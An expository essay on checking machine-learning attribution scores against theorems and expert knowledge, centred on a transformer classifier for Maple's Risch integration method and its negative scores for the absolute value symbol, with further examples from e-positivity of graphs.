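# Checking attribution explanations against mathematical theory and expert knowledge

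## What attribution scores are and what they are compared with

An attribution explanation is a set of numbers, called attribution scores, for a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each score belongs to one part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a symbol in a formula, and measures how much that part raised or lowered the model's output. People use the scores to find faults in models, to decide whether to rely on them, and sometimes to learn about the subject the model deals with. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that a prediction can be checked against a true label, but an explanation normally has no such reference. Researchers therefore look for cases where people already know, independently of the model, which parts of the input should matter. This knowledge can come from an expert's judgement or, in mathematics, from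 a theorem.

A program that tries to integrate the formula 1 + cos(x) can choose from several algorithms. Some are slow, and each fails on some formulas. A classifier reads the formula as four symbols (+, 1, cos, x) and outputs the probability that one particular algorithm will succeed. Suppose it outputs 0.92 for this formula and 0.50 for a blank reference input. An attribution method divides the difference of 0.42 among the symbols, perhaps giving 0.30 to cos, 0.05 each to + and x, and 0.02 to 1. A symbol in another formula might get −0.60, which would mean that it lowered the predicted probability of success. These numbers are illustrative. In *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines*, Barket, England and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of this kind for the mathematical software Maple and scored the symbols.

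If a theorem rules out the algorithm for every formula that contains a certain symbol, and the scores for that symbol are strongly negative, then the scores agree with the theorem. How much that agreement matters depends on what a score means.

### What a score means

The score of 0.30 for cos describes the classifier. It means that cos accounts for 0.30 of the output, relative to the blank input and under one method's rule for dividing credit. It doesn't show whether cosines make the algorithm more likely to succeed, because a badly trained classifier also has attribution scores, and those scores can accurately describe its mistakes.

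Attribution scores depend on both the reference input and the rule for dividing credit. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. Each must define, for instance, what it means for a feature to be absent, and different definitions give different scores for the same model and input. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn against reading scores causally. Most methods compute associations relative to a reference, which do not show what would happen if someone replaced cos with another function.

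Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that researchers know their analyses describe models, yet often imply that the effects they find also hold for the real phenomenon. In mathematics, the equivalent is to infer that the algorithm fails on a symbol because the classifier gives lower scores to formulas containing it, when only a proof can establish such a failure in general.

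### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be judged on its faithfulness, which is how correctly it describes what the model computes, or on its plausibility, which is how well it fits what an informed person expects. The distinction in its present form goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They took the definitions from earlier work and objected that many authors conflated the two or did not say which one they were testing. Their example was a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify each prediction. Its justifications will sound right, but nothing ties them to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg thought the combination of plausible and unfaithful may be the worst one for a judge who reads such a justification next to a prediction of reoffending.

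They proposed that tests of faithfulness should involve no human judgement of the explanation's quality and no human-provided labels. People who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation of a wrong prediction should also be able to pass, even though it will look wrong. Later evidence supports excluding human judgement. Baer and colleagues had 200 people predict the decisions of a simulated AI from explanations whose correctness the researchers had set in advance. The participants' own ratings tracked their prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

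Under this rule, comparing scores with a mathematical theorem is a test of plausibility, even though a theorem is a far firmer basis for an expectation than a specialist's opinion. The theorem is about the algorithm, and the classifier may have reached its accuracy another way. For example, it may have learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it. The table lists the possibilities, where S is a symbol on which the algorithm provably fails.

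| | Plausible: the scores single out S | Implausible: the scores single out something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The classifier relies on S, and the scores show it. | The classifier relies on a shortcut, such as a harmless symbol that often accompanied failures in the training data, and the scores show it. |
| **Unfaithful** | The classifier relies on the shortcut, but the scores point to S. | The classifier relies on S, but the scores point to an irrelevant symbol. |

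Someone who has only the scores and the theorem can tell which column a case is in, but not which row. Agreement between the scores and the theorem doesn't show whether the classifier uses S at all.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, produced both of the mixed cases in an image experiment. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a coloured square in one corner that matched the type of garment in up to 95% of the training images. An ordinary network learned to use the square. Explanations that highlighted the square could then score very well on a faithfulness test, which alters features in order of their attributed importance and measures how the output changes, even though a person explaining the picture would point to the garment. The researchers also trained networks with extra objectives that favour the garment. In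 one case, with the square at its most predictive, a combination of these objectives improved accuracy when the square no longer matched the class and shifted the explanations well onto the garment, but faithfulness fell. They interpret this to mean that the training had changed the explanation more than it had changed the model.

The averages fit that reading. Objectives that act on the explanations raised the average share of attribution on the garment by as much as 14 percentage points, but raised average accuracy under changed shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on versions of the images reduced to the garment raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The benchmark is artificial, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other data, but the experiment shows that attributions can agree well with a human reference while the model relies on something else.

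In practice, experts see some explanations that are faithful to the model but implausible to them. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) calls these explanations counterintuitive, because they describe the model correctly but contradict what the expert knows. Evaluators can be tempted to count them as failures of the explanation method. *Position* (2024) describes this habit in medical imaging, where evaluators assume that the right explanation of a tumour prediction is a mask showing the tumour.

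Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). One common test keeps only the features with the highest scores and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another deletes those features and measures how far the prediction drops. A third changes the input at random and checks whether the scores predict the change in output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. In their view, the word "faithful" leaves choices open, and whoever runs a test must justify those choices by how the explanation will be used. Jacovi and Goldberg had already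 urged the field to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

### What a comparison can change

When attribution scores disagree with an accepted fact, the explanation, the model, or the accepted fact itself may be wrong. Which one to doubt depends on what else is known.

If an engineer has built a model by hand and knows exactly which symbols it uses, wrong scores are evidence against the attribution method. If the scores have passed independent tests of faithfulness, a mismatch with a theorem is evidence against the model, which has probably learned a shortcut and may fail on formulas unlike its training data. If both the scores and the model have held up, the error may be in the human knowledge they are compared with. Attribution scores cannot overturn a correct proof, but they can reveal that a conjecture is too narrow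 or that code fails to apply a theorem properly. England (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Symbolic Integration Algorithm Selection* that the scores in the Maple study drew attention to a check missing from the existing program, which the developers could add whether or not they adopted the classifier.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish between model audit, in which the analyst holds a standard and is sceptical of the model, and scientific inference, in which the analyst trusts the model and hopes to learn from it. They insist on several rounds of audit before any inference. Without those audits, someone who revises a theory to fit the model may write the model's shortcut into it.

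### Why mathematics suits the test

A computer can often calculate the labels for mathematical data, whereas the label on a medical image is often a doctor's opinion. To label a formula, Barket and colleagues ran all 13 of Maple's integration methods on it and recorded which succeeded. For sin(x), seven do. They labelled about 1.5 million training formulas this way, which took more computation than the training itself. *Machine Learning meets Algebraic Combinatorics* (Chau, Jenne and colleagues, 2025) offers nine collections of research-level examples, some with as many as ten million entries. In *Mathematical Data Science*, Douglas and Lee (2025) say the essential virtue of such data is its simple and precise definition, which lets people state the results precisely too.

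Attribution scores can also be compared with a proven theorem, which may give a necessary, sufficient or exact condition for an algorithm to succeed. A necessary condition must hold for the algorithm to succeed. A sufficient condition guarantees success whenever it holds. An exact condition is both, so it holds in every successful case and in no other. For divisibility by 6, being even is necessary, being a multiple of 12 is sufficient, and being a multiple of both 2 and 3 is exact.

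A necessary condition for an algorithm's success can be far from sufficient. Maple has a quick check for an integration method called Trager, and if the check rejects a formula, this proves that the method will fail on it. Passing the check is therefore necessary for success, but in tests by Barket and colleagues, the method succeeded on fewer than 16% of the formulas that passed. A precondition, meaning a condition under which an algorithm is proven to work, is sufficient but may not be necessary, because the algorithm may also work on some inputs that don't meet it.

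Exact conditions are rarer and more valuable. Chau and colleagues describe one success with quivers, which are networks of arrows that mathematicians transform by fixed local rules. Researchers applied a standard explanation tool to a trained neural network and recovered theorems that characterise which quivers belong to certain families. These theorems were already known, so the researchers had something definite to check the explanations against.

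Mathematicians can also look for counterexamples, since one is enough to refute a general claim. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2025) describes a project by Welleck and colleagues that used an evolutionary search to find failures in networks trained to integrate. The networks scored almost perfectly on ordinary test sets, but the search found small changes to solved problems that made them fail. They also regularly failed to integrate the sum of two expressions that they could integrate separately.

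Models can still score well by using shortcuts. The same collections from Chau and colleagues include a task about Schubert polynomials, a family of polynomials indexed by permutations. The product of two of them is a sum of others with whole-number coefficients, and the task is to predict a coefficient from three permutations. Language models wrote short programs for this task, and some scored 100% on the test set by relying on a pattern created by the way the researchers generated the data. To get examples with coefficient zero, the researchers had swapped two entries in one permutation of a non-zero example. A swap always changes whether a permutation's length, the number of pairs it puts out of order, is odd or even, so checking the parity of the three lengths together classified every example correctly. Parity gives a necessary condition for a non-zero coefficient, since the lengths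 must match, but it was sufficient here only because of how the data were sampled. The researchers have since repaired the data. The episode supports Douglas and Lee's warning that a dataset is usually a sample from the objects mathematicians want to understand, and may not represent them.

### Computer algebra systems and safe algorithm selection

Many of the clearest cases come from computer algebra systems, programs such as Maple and SymPy that manipulate formulas exactly instead of approximating them with decimals. Barket, England and Gerhard (2023) write in *Machine Learning for Symbolic Integration Algorithm Selection* that such a system should return a correct answer or no answer, which leaves little room for a model that writes down integrals unchecked. Lample and Charton reported in 2020 that their neural network solved more integrals within a time limit than leading systems did.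 Pickering, Del Rio Almajano and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI Insights for Symbolic Computation*, object that the comparison treated running out of time and giving a wrong answer as the same kind of failure, although the two are very different to users who need exact results. Barket and colleagues (2025) consider even 99% accuracy too low for a model that replaces an exact algorithm.

However, many choices inside these systems cannot make the answer wrong. Maple's integration methods all give valid antiderivatives when they succeed. For sin(x), one method returns −cos(x) and another returns −2/(1 + tan²(x/2)), which differs only by a constant. The choice affects running time and how readable the result is. Pickering and colleagues point out that developers often make such choices with rules of thumb that nobody has validated or even documented, which makes these choices good candidates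 for machine learning.

A classifier that picks among exact algorithms can therefore be wrong without doing much harm. If it predicts success and the algorithm fails, the system wastes some time. If it predicts failure for an algorithm that would have worked, another may succeed, and the system can try the skipped algorithms at the end. Without that last step, the system might miss an answer, but it would still not return a false one.

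*Replacing Heuristic Ordering with Learned Policies for Symbolic Integration* (John, Barket and England, 2026) applies the same division of labour to SymPy. The model ranks 24 integration rules, SymPy applies the chosen rule, and differentiation verifies the result. The model needed 76.6% fewer function calls than SymPy's fixed order, but on an independent set of 1,832 textbook and research problems, it and the comparison methods each solved fewer than half. England said in July 2026 that Maple's 2027 release should include a learned selector.

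## The leading case: the Risch algorithm and the absolute value function

The missing check that England reported was discovered in a study of how Maple selects which integration methods to try. Barket and colleagues trained classifiers to make this selection and computed attribution scores for them. In the classifier for one method, the Risch algorithm, the symbol for the absolute value function had strongly negative scores, and computer algebra specialists found a reason for this in the theory of the algorithm. Whether the theory predicts such scores depends on what it establishes about absolute values, and the researchers have described this in different ways.

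### How Maple chooses an integration method

When a user asks Maple for an antiderivative, it does some preparation and looks the formula up in a table. It then tries its integration methods in the same order for every formula and returns the first answer it gets. In their 2025 work on ranking these methods, Barket and colleagues note that mathematicians have tuned the order by hand over several decades. Because the order is fixed, a slow method that comes early can waste time on formulas it cannot integrate.

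To limit this waste, some methods have a guard, which is quick code that checks whether the method is worth trying on an input. A guard often checks only the type of formula. The guard for the Gosper method tests whether the formula's derivative divided by the formula is a ratio of polynomials. For e^(x²) the result is 2x, so the formula passes. For sin(x) it is cos(x)/sin(x), which is not a ratio of polynomials, so Maple skips Gosper.

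Barket and colleagues call Maple's check for Trager a perfect guard, because the method always fails on formulas that the check rejects. They list two more, for Gosper and PseudoElliptic. A method can still fail on most of the formulas that pass its perfect guard. PseudoElliptic could integrate only about 2% of the 19,287 test formulas that passed its guard.

### The Risch algorithm and elementary functions

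Symbolica, the developer of a computer algebra library, defines elementary functions as those built from constants and variables with finitely many arithmetic operations, exponentials, logarithms, algebraic functions such as roots, and compositions of these. Sines and cosines count because they can be written using complex exponentials. The derivative of an elementary function is always elementary, but its antiderivative may not be, and e^(−x²) is a standard example.

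Robert Risch published an algorithm in 1969 that decides whether an elementary function has an elementary antiderivative and, if so, finds it. The algorithm works inside a differential field, a collection of functions closed under addition, subtraction, multiplication, differentiation, and division except by zero. The simplest such field contains the ratios of polynomials in x. The algorithm adds the other ingredients of the formula being integrated one at a time, and each must be logarithmic, exponential or algebraic over the field built so far, according to *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024). For 1/(x ln x), the only new ingredient is θ = ln x, whose derivative θ′ is 1/x. The formula becomes θ′/θ, so its antiderivative is ln θ, or ln(ln x).

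The algorithm rests on a theorem by Liouville, as *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) explains. If a function has an elementary antiderivative, then the antiderivative has the form

v₀ + c₁ ln(v₁) + … + cₘ ln(vₘ),

where the c's are constants and the v's already belong to the function's own field. Integration can introduce new logarithms, but nothing else.

For e^(−x²), the theorem leaves only candidates of the form p·e^(−x²), where p is a ratio of polynomials. Differentiating a candidate and setting the result equal to e^(−x²) gives the condition p′ − 2xp = 1. If p had a pole, p′ would have a higher-order pole that nothing else in the equation could cancel. If p were a non-zero polynomial, 2xp would have a higher degree than every other term. No p works, so e^(−x²) has no elementary antiderivative.

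This guarantee applies to the algorithm in theory. A standard textbook takes more than 100 pages to explain it, and Barket and colleagues say that no computer algebra system has implemented it in full. They add that existing implementations have trouble with algebraic functions. The Risch method in JuliaSymbolics' *SymbolicIntegration.jl*, an open-source package, does not handle square roots at all. The original algorithm also excludes special functions, which are named non-elementary functions such as the error function. Geddes, in *Algorithms for Indefinite and Definite Integration in Maple*, mentions later extensions to algebraic and special functions. Maple's Risch method can therefore fail on a formula that the theory covers, and might succeed on one that the original theory does not.

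### The classifiers and their accuracy

Barket and colleagues used 1.5 million formulas for training and 60,000 for testing, with equal shares from six generators:

- FWD integrates random formulas with a computer algebra system and keeps the successes.
- BWD starts from a random antiderivative and differentiates it to get the formula.
- IBP uses integration by parts to make new examples from known ones.
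- SUB does the same with the substitution rule.
- RISCH follows the steps of the Risch algorithm on a formula with unknown coefficients, then chooses coefficients that make it integrable.
- LIOUVILLE builds an antiderivative in the form given by Liouville's theorem and differentiates it.

The first three generators come from *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019). SUB comes from an earlier study, *Symbolic Integration Algorithm Selection with Machine Learning* (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2024), and the same group developed the other two. The generators produce quite different formulas. In Lample and Charton's data, BWD formulas averaged 70 symbols and FWD formulas 19.

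The researchers wrote each formula as a sequence of symbols and simplified its numbers. They kept 0, 1 and 2, because (x + 1)¹ and (x + 1)⁻¹ integrate very differently, and replaced other numbers with placeholders that record only how many digits they have. They then removed duplicates, so that two formulas would not both appear if they differed only in, for example, whether a coefficient was 15 or 16.

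For each method, they trained a separate transformer, a type of neural network common in language processing, to predict success or failure. Each transformer had four layers, four attention heads and a width of 128. Lample and Charton's network, which generated whole antiderivatives, was larger, with six layers, eight heads and a width of 512. A smaller network was enough for a yes-or-no question and ran faster.

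For the four methods with guards, the researchers compared precision, the share of accepted formulas that the method then integrates. Low precision means Maple often starts a method that then fails.

| Method | What the guard checks for | Perfect guard? | Guard's precision | Transformer's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager | A radical algebraic function | Yes | 15.88% | 92.21% |
| PseudoElliptic | A radical function | Yes | 2.03% | 62.86% |
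| Gosper | A derivative-to-formula ratio that is a ratio of polynomials | Yes | 80.21% | 92.08% |
| MeijerG | A special or algebraic function | Not listed as one | 57.78% | 89.58% |

The transformers were also more accurate overall in all four cases. But a transformer's "no" is only a prediction, not a proof like a perfect guard's. Barket and colleagues suggest combining transformers with perfect guards. On the formulas that the perfect guards could not reject, the transformers were still 86% to 98% accurate.

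The percentages do not quite fit the stated test set size of 60,000 formulas. The Trager guard wrongly accepted about 16,200 formulas, an error rate of 32.45%, which implies a total of about 50,000. The Gosper figures give the same total. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison between guards and transformers, but it matters for reproducing the results.

Risch is one of the seven methods without a guard. Maple runs these whenever it reaches them, so the researchers compared each transformer with a rule that always predicts success. Risch succeeded on 89.35% of the test formulas, so for Risch this rule was 89.35% accurate. The transformer was 94.53% accurate, which cut the error rate roughly in half, from 10.65% to 5.47%. It therefore recognised at least 48% of the formulas on which Risch fails. The exact share is unknown because the researchers gave no precision for the methods without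 guards.

The high success rate partly reflects the choice of data. One-sixth of the formulas came from the RISCH generator, which is designed to produce formulas that the algorithm can integrate. In the earlier selection study, Barket and colleagues also discarded every formula on which all of Maple's methods had failed, and the guard study mostly reused that data preparation. Maple's users probably enter harder formulas.

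The time saved is less certain than the accuracy. A guard takes about a millionth of a second. Barket and colleagues give 0.0895 seconds for a transformer, but they describe this in one place as the time for a batch of 1,024 formulas and in another as the time for a single formula. Their appendix reports 0.0495 seconds for a batch of 256, which supports the batch interpretation. Both batch times are under 0.0002 seconds per formula. Either way, the transformers are much slower than the guards, and the researchers left the overall saving to future work.

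In a 2025 follow-up, Barket and colleagues combined success classifiers like these with a second model that ranks the methods by predicted answer length. On 50,000 elementary formulas, the combination needed 57,411 attempts to find answers, 39% fewer than the 93,845 needed with ranking alone. However, it chose the method with the shortest answer slightly less often, 87.8% of the time instead of 89.6%, because the classifiers sometimes ruled that method out.

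### The scores for the absolute value symbol

Barket and colleagues interpreted the transformers with layer integrated gradients. This is a version of integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. A symbol such as cos cannot change gradually into another symbol, so they applied the method to the embedding layer, which turns each symbol into a list of numbers that can change gradually. They used 50 steps along the path and their software's default baseline.

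In the Risch classifier, the scores for the absolute value symbol, abs, were negative in every formula the researchers examined, and usually strongly negative. When they aggregated the scores over all the test formulas that contained abs, abs was the most negative symbol.

They took this pattern to domain experts and found the resulting interpretation satisfying. The Risch algorithm is suited to elementary functions, which do not include the absolute value function, and it "is not proven to work" when its field includes the absolute value. They cite as their source the textbook *Modern Computer Algebra*, which Gerhard, one of the study's authors, co-wrote.

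The explanation draws on strong expertise, but it came after the scores. The researchers could look for patterns in eleven classifiers, and they reported one symbol in one of them. If the most negative symbol had been a square root, an expert could have explained that too, because Risch implementations have trouble with algebraic functions. The match would be stronger evidence if someone had named abs before seeing any scores.

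### Why absolute values do not fit the theory

The experts' explanation has a mathematical basis that does not depend on whether anyone calls |x| elementary. Suppose a field of functions on the real line contains both x and |x|. Since |x|² = x²,

(|x| − x)(|x| + x) = 0.

The product (|x| − x)(|x| + x) is zero because |x|² = x². In a field, a product can be zero only if one of its factors is zero, so |x| would have to equal x or −x. But |x| equals x only when x ≥ 0, and equals −x only when x ≤ 0, so no field can contain both x and |x| as functions on the whole real line. The Risch algorithm begins by building a field, so it cannot represent |x| correctly on the whole line.

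Writing |x| as √(x²) does not avoid the problem. The two are equal for every real x, and √(x²) is elementary by Symbolica's definition because it only needs a power and a root. But a new algebraic ingredient must be a root of a polynomial that does not factor over the existing field. The function √x qualifies because y² − x does not factor. For √(x²), the polynomial is y² − x², which factors into (y − x)(y + x). The algorithm would have to replace √(x²) with either x or −x, and each is wrong on half of the real line. Lample and Charton avoided the same mistake when cleaning their data by not simplifying √((x − 1)²) to x − 1, because they made no assumption about the sign of x − 1.

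For complex numbers, the two expressions are not even equal. At x = i, √(x²) is √(−1) = i, while |x| is 1.

|x| is still easy to integrate. One antiderivative is x|x|/2, which a program can find by treating positive and negative x separately. But a program that works this way must also make the pieces meet at the corner. For |x − 1|, it might use x²/2 − x to the right of 1 and x − x²/2 to the left. Both have the correct derivative, but their values at 1 are −1/2 and 1/2, so the combined function jumps. Using it to compute the area under |x − 1| from 0 to 2 gives 0 instead of the correct value, 1.

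Whether |x| counts as elementary is partly a matter of convention. SymPy classifies its absolute value function as elementary. In 2025, Barket and colleagues listed absolute value among special functions, in a group with rounding and sign functions. Yet in the appendix to their 2024 study, they wrote that the dataset contains no special functions, even though some of its formulas contain abs. The field argument is therefore a better basis for the experts' reading than the label "elementary" or "special".

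### "Not proven to work" and "cannot be applied"

The researchers later worded the explanation differently. A short 2025 version by Barket and colleagues keeps the point that the absolute value function is not elementary, but leaves out the sentence about what is proven. In slides for a July 2026 talk, England wrote that the algorithm "cannot be applied" when the input contains abs, and that Maple's guard code did not check for this.

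The 2024 wording means only that such inputs do not meet a precondition, not that the algorithm will fail on them. "Cannot be applied" could mean that Maple's Risch method always fails on such inputs, or that nobody should use it on them because the answer might be wrong.

The difference affects how to interpret the scores, because the classifier learned from labels that record whether each method succeeded in Maple. If Risch always fails on inputs with abs, the classifier can learn this from the labels. If Risch often returns an answer that the theory does not guarantee, those cases are labelled as successes, and the classifier could not learn from them that a proof is missing. Strongly negative scores would then need another explanation.

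This also matters for Maple, because a check that rejects every formula containing abs is a perfect guard only if Risch always fails on such formulas. The symbol alone probably doesn't guarantee failure, since some absolute values are redundant. For real x, |x²| is just x², and SymPy simplifies it automatically. Maple could remove redundant absolute values before checking, or accept that the guard will sometimes skip Risch when it would have worked.

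Barket and colleagues also do not make clear which guard they wanted to change. In their 2024 study, they list Risch among the methods that have no guard, but they also say that the finding suggests a simple edit to "the existing guard code". They may have meant a step called Field, which builds the field at the start of Maple's Risch and Norman methods, though they do not say so. Field takes nearly 20% of the methods' running time, after which the method either continues or reports failure. Field therefore acts partly as a guard, and a check for abs could go before or inside it.

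### Unreported results and the study's limits

Risch's success rate on formulas that contain abs is the most useful missing number. A rate close to zero would mean that the negative scores match a real pattern in Maple's behaviour. A rate close to the overall 89.35% would mean that either the classifier has learned something mostly false or the scores are an inaccurate description of it.

This number should be easy to obtain. The data have been openly available on the research repository Zenodo since 30 October 2024 as *Dataset for Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines* (Barket, 2024). According to the paper, the code for its results and figures is there too. Each formula comes with a list that has a one for each method that succeeded and a zero for each that failed. Anyone can select the formulas with abs and count the ones for Risch.

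Even a low success rate would not show that absolute values cause the failures. The researchers did not report how many formulas with abs came from each of the six generators. If most came from one generator whose formulas are long or otherwise hard for Risch, abs could be a shortcut for recognising that generator. The RISCH generator could strengthen the effect, because it produces formulas that the algorithm can integrate. If it never produces abs, abs would be more common among failures even if it caused none of them.

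It is also unclear where the abs symbols came from. Lample and Charton generate random formulas using 15 functions, which do not include the absolute value. It may have entered through automatic simplification, since software that assumes x is real can rewrite √(x²) as |x|. In that case, abs would tend to appear in formulas that also contain other roots, which Risch implementations often handle badly. The classifier could then associate abs with failures that the roots caused.

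Barket and colleagues did not report a substitution test, replacing |x| with x or √(x²) and checking how both the prediction and the Risch algorithm's actual result change. They also did not report the scores for abs in the other classifiers. If abs lowers the predicted success of most methods, including ones that do not rely on a differential field, then the theory of the Risch algorithm is not the main explanation.

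They describe the finding as one observation about a single method, and say that domain experts are still needed to validate such findings. Their scores cover only individual symbols, and they expect that a tool for analysing groups and sequences of symbols will be needed. For example, the absolute value |x| has its own symbol, which can receive a negative score, but √(x²) expresses the same function with a root, a power, a variable and a number, each of which is harmless in many other formulas.

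## Turning a theorem into a prediction about the scores

Predicting the scores for abs from the theory of the Risch algorithm would have required three steps. The theory must imply a pattern in the labels, the classifier must learn that pattern, and the attribution method must describe the classifier correctly. A fact that implies nothing about the labels cannot predict the scores, even if it seems relevant to a specialist.

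Such a prediction therefore applies only if the training data contain enough inputs with and without the feature that should matter according to the theorem, and only if the classifier is accurate on those inputs. How much we can then predict from a theorem depends on what kind of fact it is. E-positivity, a problem in graph theory, has examples of most kinds, and researchers have already used it to test attribution scores.

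### e-positivity

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that join some pairs of them. A proper colouring gives every vertex a colour so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. In 1995 Richard Stanley introduced the chromatic symmetric function, which records all the proper colourings of a graph. Each colour has its own variable, and each proper colouring gives a product with one factor per vertex, the variable for that vertex's colour. The function is the sum of these products over all proper colourings.

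It is always possible to write the result in terms of the elementary symmetric functions e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, where eₖ is the sum of all products of k different variables. A single edge gives 2e₂, because any two colours can go on its two ends in two ways. A graph is e-positive if none of the coefficients is negative. The smallest failure is the claw, in which a central vertex has edges to three others and there are no more edges. Dahlberg, Foley and van Willigenburg (2017), in *Resolving Stanley's e-positivity of claw-contractible-free graphs*, give its function as

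e₂e₁² − 2e₂² + 5e₃e₁ + 4e₄.

The coefficient −2 means that the claw is not e-positive. The entry *Number of e-positive simple labeled graphs on n vertices* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) shows that every other graph on four vertices is e-positive. Nobody knows an exact condition for e-positivity that covers all graphs.

### What each kind of fact predicts

If a theorem shows that a condition rules out a property, it predicts a negative attribution score for that condition. *On e-positivity of trees and connected partitions* (2024) proves that a tree (a connected graph without cycles) cannot be e-positive if it has a vertex with five or more edges. Suppose a classifier trained on trees has an input that records whether such a vertex exists. That input should lower the predicted probability of e-positivity when the tree has one. The theorem gives no prediction for other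 trees, because some of them, including the claw, also aren't e-positive.

The prediction does not apply to graphs in general. In the complete graph on six vertices, where an edge joins every pair, each vertex has five edges, yet the graph is e-positive. A classifier trained on all kinds of graphs therefore need not treat a vertex with many edges as evidence against e-positivity. It would have to learn that such a vertex rules out e-positivity in a graph without cycles, and a score for either feature alone might not show this.

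If a theorem guarantees success only under a precondition, it can't be used to predict the sign of the score for inputs that don't meet the precondition. This applies to abs if the Risch algorithm is merely "not proven to work" on it. Only a count of Risch's failures on formulas with abs could justify predicting a negative score. That count is missing, and a prediction based on it would not come from the theory.

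The same caution applies to conjectures, even when they fit all the available data. Stanley published a conjecture, which he credited to Vesselin Gasharov, that every claw-free graph is Schur-positive. A graph is claw-free if no four of its vertices form a claw, and Schur-positivity is a weaker property than e-positivity, based on different building blocks. In *A counterexample to the claw-free Schur-positivity conjecture*, Prajapati (2026) refuted the conjecture with a 12-vertex graph and checked that all 216,777 connected claw-free graphs on at most 11 vertices are Schur-positive. Matherne and Morales independently found counterexamples with ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which they report in *Chromatic symmetric functions of claw-free graphs are not Schur positive*. A classifier trained on nine-vertex graphs could have given claw-freeness a positive score every time, as the conjecture would predict,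 even though the conjecture is false.

If a theorem gives a sufficient condition, we can predict a positive score where the condition holds, but we can't predict the score elsewhere. For example, a graph is e-positive if its complement contains no triangle. The complement has the same vertices as the graph and joins exactly the pairs that the graph doesn't. *Chromatic symmetric functions and H-free graphs* (Hamel, Hoàng and Tuero, 2017) cites this known result from a textbook by Stanley. An input that counts triangles in the complement should therefore raise the prediction when the count is zero. But the theorem does not imply that a graph with 30 triangles in its complement is less likely to be e-positive than one with five. A path on nine vertices has 35 triangles in its complement and is still e-positive.

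An exact characterisation predicts the sign in both directions and also says something about rank. In a complete multipartite graph, the vertices fall into groups, and edges join two vertices exactly when they belong to different groups. Sun, Wang and Wang (2026), in *An e-positive classification for complete multipartite graphs*, completed the proof that such a graph is e-positive in three cases only:

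- There is just one group.
- Every group has one or two vertices.
- One group has three vertices, and all the others, of which there is at least one, have two.

An input that records whether a graph meets this condition determines the label, so it should rank highest in an accurate classifier unless other inputs together carry the same information. However, the theorem may not predict the sign of the score for an input that records only part of the condition. For example, the claw, a complete multipartite graph with groups of three and one, is not e-positive, but adding a vertex to the smaller group makes it e-positive. An input that records only whether there is a group of three could therefore have a positive score in one graph and a negative score in another.

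Complexity bounds limit how much work an algorithm needs as its input grows, so they are relevant to models that predict running time. Dahlberg and colleagues use a formula of Stanley's that computes the chromatic symmetric function by adding one term for every subset of the edges. A program that applies this formula directly adds 2ᵐ terms for a graph with m edges, so each extra edge doubles the work. In a model of that program's running time, the number of edges should rank near the top, and its score should be positive when the baseline, the reference input for the scores, is a graph with fewer edges. This prediction is unusually firm because 2ᵐ is an exact count. Many published bounds are upper limits for the worst case, and typical inputs may take far less time. An upper limit alone is not enough to predict the sign of a score, but a lower limit that applies to every input of a given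 size does imply that large enough inputs are slow.

### When the inputs hide the condition

A classifier cannot learn even a clear pattern in the labels if the encoding removes the information it would need. Barket and colleagues used the same placeholder for every whole number from 3 to 9, so x³√(1 + x⁴) and x⁴√(1 + x⁴) become the same sequence of symbols. The first has the antiderivative (1 + x⁴)^(3/2)/6, but a theorem by Chebyshev implies that the second has no elementary antiderivative. This exact pair should not occur in the Maple data, which contain only formulas with known antiderivatives. But no classifier could learn a condition that depends on the difference between these exponents, so no score could reveal one.

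Data can also lack the relevant examples. The MeijerG guard's rule covers special and algebraic functions, but Barket and colleagues used only the algebraic half because, they report, the data include no special functions. A classifier trained on these data has learned nothing about the missing symbols, so the special-function half of the rule gives no prediction about its scores. Rare examples cause a similar problem. Only 47 of the 261,080 connected graphs on nine vertices are trees, so a classifier could ignore the theorem about trees completely and lose almost no accuracy.

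Sometimes none of a classifier's inputs corresponds to the condition in a theorem. *A quantitative way to e-positivity of trees* (2025) recounts Wolfgang's proof that a connected e-positive graph on n vertices must have a connected partition of every type, meaning that for every way of writing n as a sum, the vertices can be divided into connected groups of those sizes. The claw has no such partition for 4 = 2 + 2, because both pairs would need the central vertex. A connected graph that is missing a partition is therefore not e-positive, but if a classifier receives only summary numbers, such as the number of edges, this theorem gives no predicted score for any of its inputs.

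Whether a formula meets a condition often depends on how its symbols combine. Maple's Gosper guard accepts x·eˣ because the formula's derivative divided by the formula is (x + 1)/x, a ratio of polynomials. It rejects x + eˣ because the same calculation gives (1 + eˣ)/(x + eˣ), which isn't a ratio of polynomials. The two formulas differ only in their operator, but a plus sign doesn't always cause rejection, since (x + 1)·eˣ also passes. The Gosper condition therefore doesn't predict a consistently positive or negative attribution score for either the exponential or the plus sign, even though the guard is perfect.

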